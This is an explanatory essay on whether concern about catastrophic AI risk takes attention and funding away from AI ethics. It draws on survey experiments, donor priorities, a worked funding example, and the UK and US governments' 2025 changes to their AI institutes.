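Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five subjects for joint research: what tests of AI can establish, how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other, who should have access to open models, what happens when many AI systems interact, and how public oversight could restrain companies that are racing each other. Interaction between AI systems is the least studied of these, with only six papers. Purchasing agents at two manufacturers might each be safe when tested alone, but if both use the same model, one flaw could disable both companies on the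 same day. Ethics researchers might then ask which workers and suppliers would bear the loss.

*Bridging the gap* proposes that the two camps borrow a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, both might want a law that makes companies report serious incidents. Ethics researchers could use the reports to find people harmed by a system, and safety researchers could use them to look for early signs of losing control of AI.

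However, the two fields can still compete for funding even though they share problems, because two projects that would help each other once under way may need the same grant to start. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study but say it may be one of the main causes of the hostility. They also accept that keeping the fields apart has advantages, since separate groups can try different approaches and a forced merger might weaken both.

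### When growth in one field costs the other

Suppose a foundation gives $100 million a year to AI research, $40 million for ethics and $60 million for safety. Then its trustees become alarmed about extinction. The table shows three possible outcomes, in millions of dollars.

| Case | Without the alarm | With the alarm | Effect on ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget is fixed | Ethics 40, safety 60 | Ethics 20, safety 80 | −20 |
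| The alarm brings in 50 of new money | Ethics 40, safety 60 | Ethics 50, safety 100 | +10 |
| The budget would have grown by 50 anyway | Ethics 60, safety 90 | Ethics 50, safety 100 | −10 |

In both cases where the budget grows, ethics funding rises from $40 million to $50 million while its share falls from 40% to 33%. Alarm about catastrophic risk helped ethics if it brought in the new money and hurt it if the money was coming anyway, but an outsider can't tell which happened from these figures alone.

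Alarm about catastrophic risk reduces funding for AI ethics only if it cuts the field's share of the total by a larger factor than it increases the total. Here the share falls from 40% to 33.3%, so to keep ethics funding from falling, the alarm must make the total at least 20% larger than it would otherwise have been. It makes the total 50% larger in the case with new money and no larger in the other two.

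A person can become more worried about extinction and job losses at the same time, but a parliament has a nearly fixed amount of hearing time to divide among issues.

### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

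The extinction headlines worked, in that readers rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If catastrophe distracts people, their ratings of immediate harms should have gone down:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect in an earlier experiment | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
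| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after correction for the many effects tested. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance. It did not reappear in June, but the June experiment was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

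In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. This is good evidence that reading a few alarming stories does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. The experiments are less informative about the effects of years of news coverage. They compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, but in a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about biased software. Participants also rated the dangers separately, so they could give both a high score. Asking them to choose between the dangers would be a harder test. Hoes and Gilardi did have participants rank the risks in the first two experiments, but judged the distraction argument by the ratings.

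Some readers have claimed more than the result shows. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Its discussion of the question mentions no replication by another team.

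Opinion has also moved since 2024. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. People who take extinction that seriously might trade it off against other concerns more than the 2024 participants did, so the experiments would be worth repeating.

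Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and suggest that people campaigning about catastrophic risk may have a reason to talk about present harms. They argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. The team came from organisations that want to engage the public on AI, so they were looking for effective messages, not testing the distraction argument. If they are right, the two concerns may support each other in a campaign even where they compete for grants.

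### Money

Donors to AI safety took money from AI ethics only if they would otherwise have given it to AI ethics. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, probably would not have, since its other main causes include global health, farm animals and pandemics. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, lists the movement's interests as global poverty, animal suffering, nuclear war and bioterrorism, alongside AI. If Coefficient's safety grants displaced any of its other spending, it was more likely spending on malaria nets than on studies of biased software.

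A donor's other causes show its preferences, but they are only indirect evidence of what it would have done about AI if nobody had warned of catastrophe. A donor whose fortune came from Facebook might well have taken an interest in how algorithms affect people. There is no published record of a safety donor turning down an ethics project to fund a safety one, but donors seldom publish what they turn down.

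Displacement is more plausible where one budget covers both fields. Schmidt Sciences funds safety research and also helped pay for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's work on joining the fields, so it can choose between the two. Inside a company, the people who test for bias and the people who test for weapons risks may draw on the same payroll and computers. The US National Science Foundation once ran a programme on fairness in AI and now runs one on controlling and understanding AI systems. The fairness programme had planned only three rounds, and the agency has since turned against diversity work for political reasons, so the change may not be a case of displacement.

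The totals show no sign that ethics has shrunk as safety has grown. Conferences publish far more ethics papers than in 2020, and Humanity AI made its pledge after safety funding had already risen sharply. But as in the worked example, ethics publishing and funding could have grown more if safety had grown less.

A better test would compare the ethics grants of donors who support both fields before and after they began to fund safety. People who have made fortunes from AI shares may soon provide more cases. Most of their gifts would be new money, so a safety grant need not reduce anyone's ethics budget. It could still draw researchers away from ethics, because the supply of good researchers grows more slowly than the funding.

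### The British institute's new name

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would study serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This is the clearest case of a government explicitly excluding an ethics subject from a safety body's work.

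It is less clear that the institute's work changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer focus on bias and disinformation, which implies that it had before. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle described the institute's priorities as those the team had always had. He said that bias was the responsibility of other parts of the department, which ran a Fairness Innovation Challenge and supported AI assurance. He gave no budget for either, so his statement does not show whether they could make up for an institute that left bias out.

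The new remit doesn't separate present harms from future ones either. The institute set up a new team to deal with criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. The subjects the government excluded were politically contentious. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff were not politicians and did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination.

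Safety advocates may have had some influence on the renaming. They had helped make catastrophic risk a subject for government, and the institute kept most of what they wanted while fairness stayed outside its remit. Critics can fairly ask why bias did not get its own institute. The timing suggests other pressures too. The renaming came days after a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, JD Vance, called for less regulation, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's declaration. Fortune linked the change to this turn away from regulation, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence of motive.

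### The American removal of fairness

In the United States, the government's hostility to fairness work explains the change much better. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a new agreement to the outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. Wired reported that the agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to B&T's *Trump wants America First AI*. The old agreement had encouraged them to find and fix bias related to gender, race, age or wealth, while the new one asked them to reduce "ideological bias". Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* goes further, saying NIST told the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives.

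The term "AI safety" was removed at the same time as fairness, which would be surprising if safety advocates had pushed fairness out. A month earlier, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) had reported alarm at the prospect of job cuts among the government's AI safety staff. Under the previous government, the same institute's agreement had included work on both safety and fairness.

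The Trump administration was also open about its reasons, which were objections to fairness work itself and did not depend on any view about superintelligence. In July 2025 Trump signed an order that barred federal agencies from buying AI models with "ideological agendas", a category in which it included diversity, equity and inclusion. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order called such ideas an "existential threat" to reliable AI. The administration's AI plan told NIST to take misinformation, diversity and climate change out of its guidance on AI risk, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*.

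In 2026 the administration attacked the safety movement as well. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports that Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In September the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to Khaleej Times, the White House accused the movement in a memo of caring more about shrimp than families. Forlini's article attributes the campaign to fears that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. The administration's attacks on both fields more likely reflect a general dislike of limits on AI than a decision to sacrifice one field for the other.

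Talk of extinction could still harm AI ethics by provoking a backlash against all regulation. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned that if people equate AI safety with extinction risk, those who don't believe in that risk may resist all safety measures. The Fortune article reports a similar worry, that the attacks on effective altruism could break up the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. But such a backlash cannot explain why fairness disappeared from the NIST agreement, because the Pentagon's campaign began 18 months after that.
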